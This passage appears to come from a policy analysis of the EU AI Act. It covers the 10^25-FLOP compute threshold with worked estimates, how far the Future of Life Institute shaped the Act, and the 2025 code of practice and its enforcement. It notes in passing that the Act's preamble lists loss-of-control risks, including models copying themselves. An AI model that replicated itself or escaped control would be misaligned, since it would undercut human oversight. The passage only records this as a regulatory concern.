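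The law presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication or an addition. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

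6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations and fall below it. GPT-3, FLI's main example in its early papers, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, or about 3% of the threshold, so its provider would have had only the basic duties under the final rules.

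Compute is useful as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate other models as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that the model is an exception.

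Compared with FLI's requests of July 2023, the result was mixed:

| FLI's request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put the duties in the law itself, not in a later act by the Commission | Articles 53 and 55 | Taken |
| Cover all general-purpose AI, not only foundation models | One category, with extra duties for systemic risk | Mostly taken |
| Remove the exception for developers that rule out high-risk uses | No such exception from the duties on models | Taken |
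| Create a European AI agency | An AI Office inside the Commission | Altered |
| Require outside assessment before sale | Developers test their own models | Refused |
| Require "know your customer" checks | No such duty | Refused |

### How much FLI changed

FLI's best claim to influence is over the French draft. FLI had published detailed duties for developers two months earlier, when few politicians had heard of large language models. ChatGPT and AI Now's brief both came after the draft, so they can't explain it.

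FLI's and France's definitions of general-purpose AI use the same examples in nearly the same order: image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. Both took the list from the Slovenian draft, so the similarity doesn't show that FLI influenced France. FLI's own addition was to cover "unintended purposes", which France left out by covering only systems "intended by the provider" to perform general functions.

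The shared article numbers, 4a to 4c, are also weak evidence, because FLI knew by May that France was considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a. Articles with the same number in the two texts also mostly do different things.

The idea has several possible sources besides FLI. In November 2021 Slovenia reported that several governments wanted to reconsider how the law divided responsibility between companies in the supply chain. Six months later, France gave much the same reason for its draft. FLI credited the argument about the burden on small companies to ALLAI, an organization for responsible AI that had already published it. FLI also acknowledged that the German MEP Axel Voss had already suggested a version of its proposal to cover general-purpose systems by default. France could therefore have reached its position without reading anything by FLI, though FLI probably helped the argument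 spread.

Even without the earlier campaign, the EU would almost certainly have put some duties on the developers of general-purpose models after ChatGPT. Parliament wrote its own article in 2023 and did not need the French one. The campaign may still have affected the timing by getting governments used to the subject before it became urgent. Otherwise, the negotiators might have left general-purpose AI for a later law. This is plausible but hard to test, since the Council had planned to leave the details for later anyway.

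The preamble to the final Act contains a more surprising trace of the AI safety organizations. Its list of possible systemic risks includes problems of control related to "alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Asilomar principles covered both subjects in 2017, when hardly anyone outside the field was discussing them. But the preamble attributes the list to "international approaches", and the phrase about models copying themselves also appears in a code of conduct that the G7 countries issued in October 2023. The idea reached the EU through governments and companies that had taken it up, so FLI deserves at most part of the credit for making it respectable.

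The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also runs a website with the text of the Act and a newsletter on its progress. People on every side of the debate could use them, which gave FLI visibility in Brussels, but this is not evidence that FLI changed the Act's wording.

### The code of practice and enforcement

The duties are general, so the Act provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Developers don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a simpler way to show they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed FLI's 2015 letter, chaired one of the working groups, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of another. Bengio and Anderljung had much more direct influence over the code than FLI had over the Act.

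The companies lobbied against the early drafts of the code of practice. In a confidential paper from early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" (quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory, *Coded for Privileged Access*). By March 2025, politicians who had helped shape the Act feared that the EU was giving way to American companies and the Trump administration (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). The US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

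The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code also calls for independent evaluators in many cases, which partly provides the outside assessment that the Act does not require. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Corporate Europe Observatory had argued that the companies had weakened the code, but Meta's refusal suggests that they did not get everything they wanted.

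The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office needs technical help to do this. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported on a €9.08 million tender for contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess risks. This is little compared with what companies spend developing their models, and the office will often depend on those companies for information.

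In the spring of 2026, governments were still arguing over the AI Office's powers while the EU was amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. One open question in April was whether the AI Office or national authorities should supervise products built by the same company as the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT (Council of the EU, 2026).
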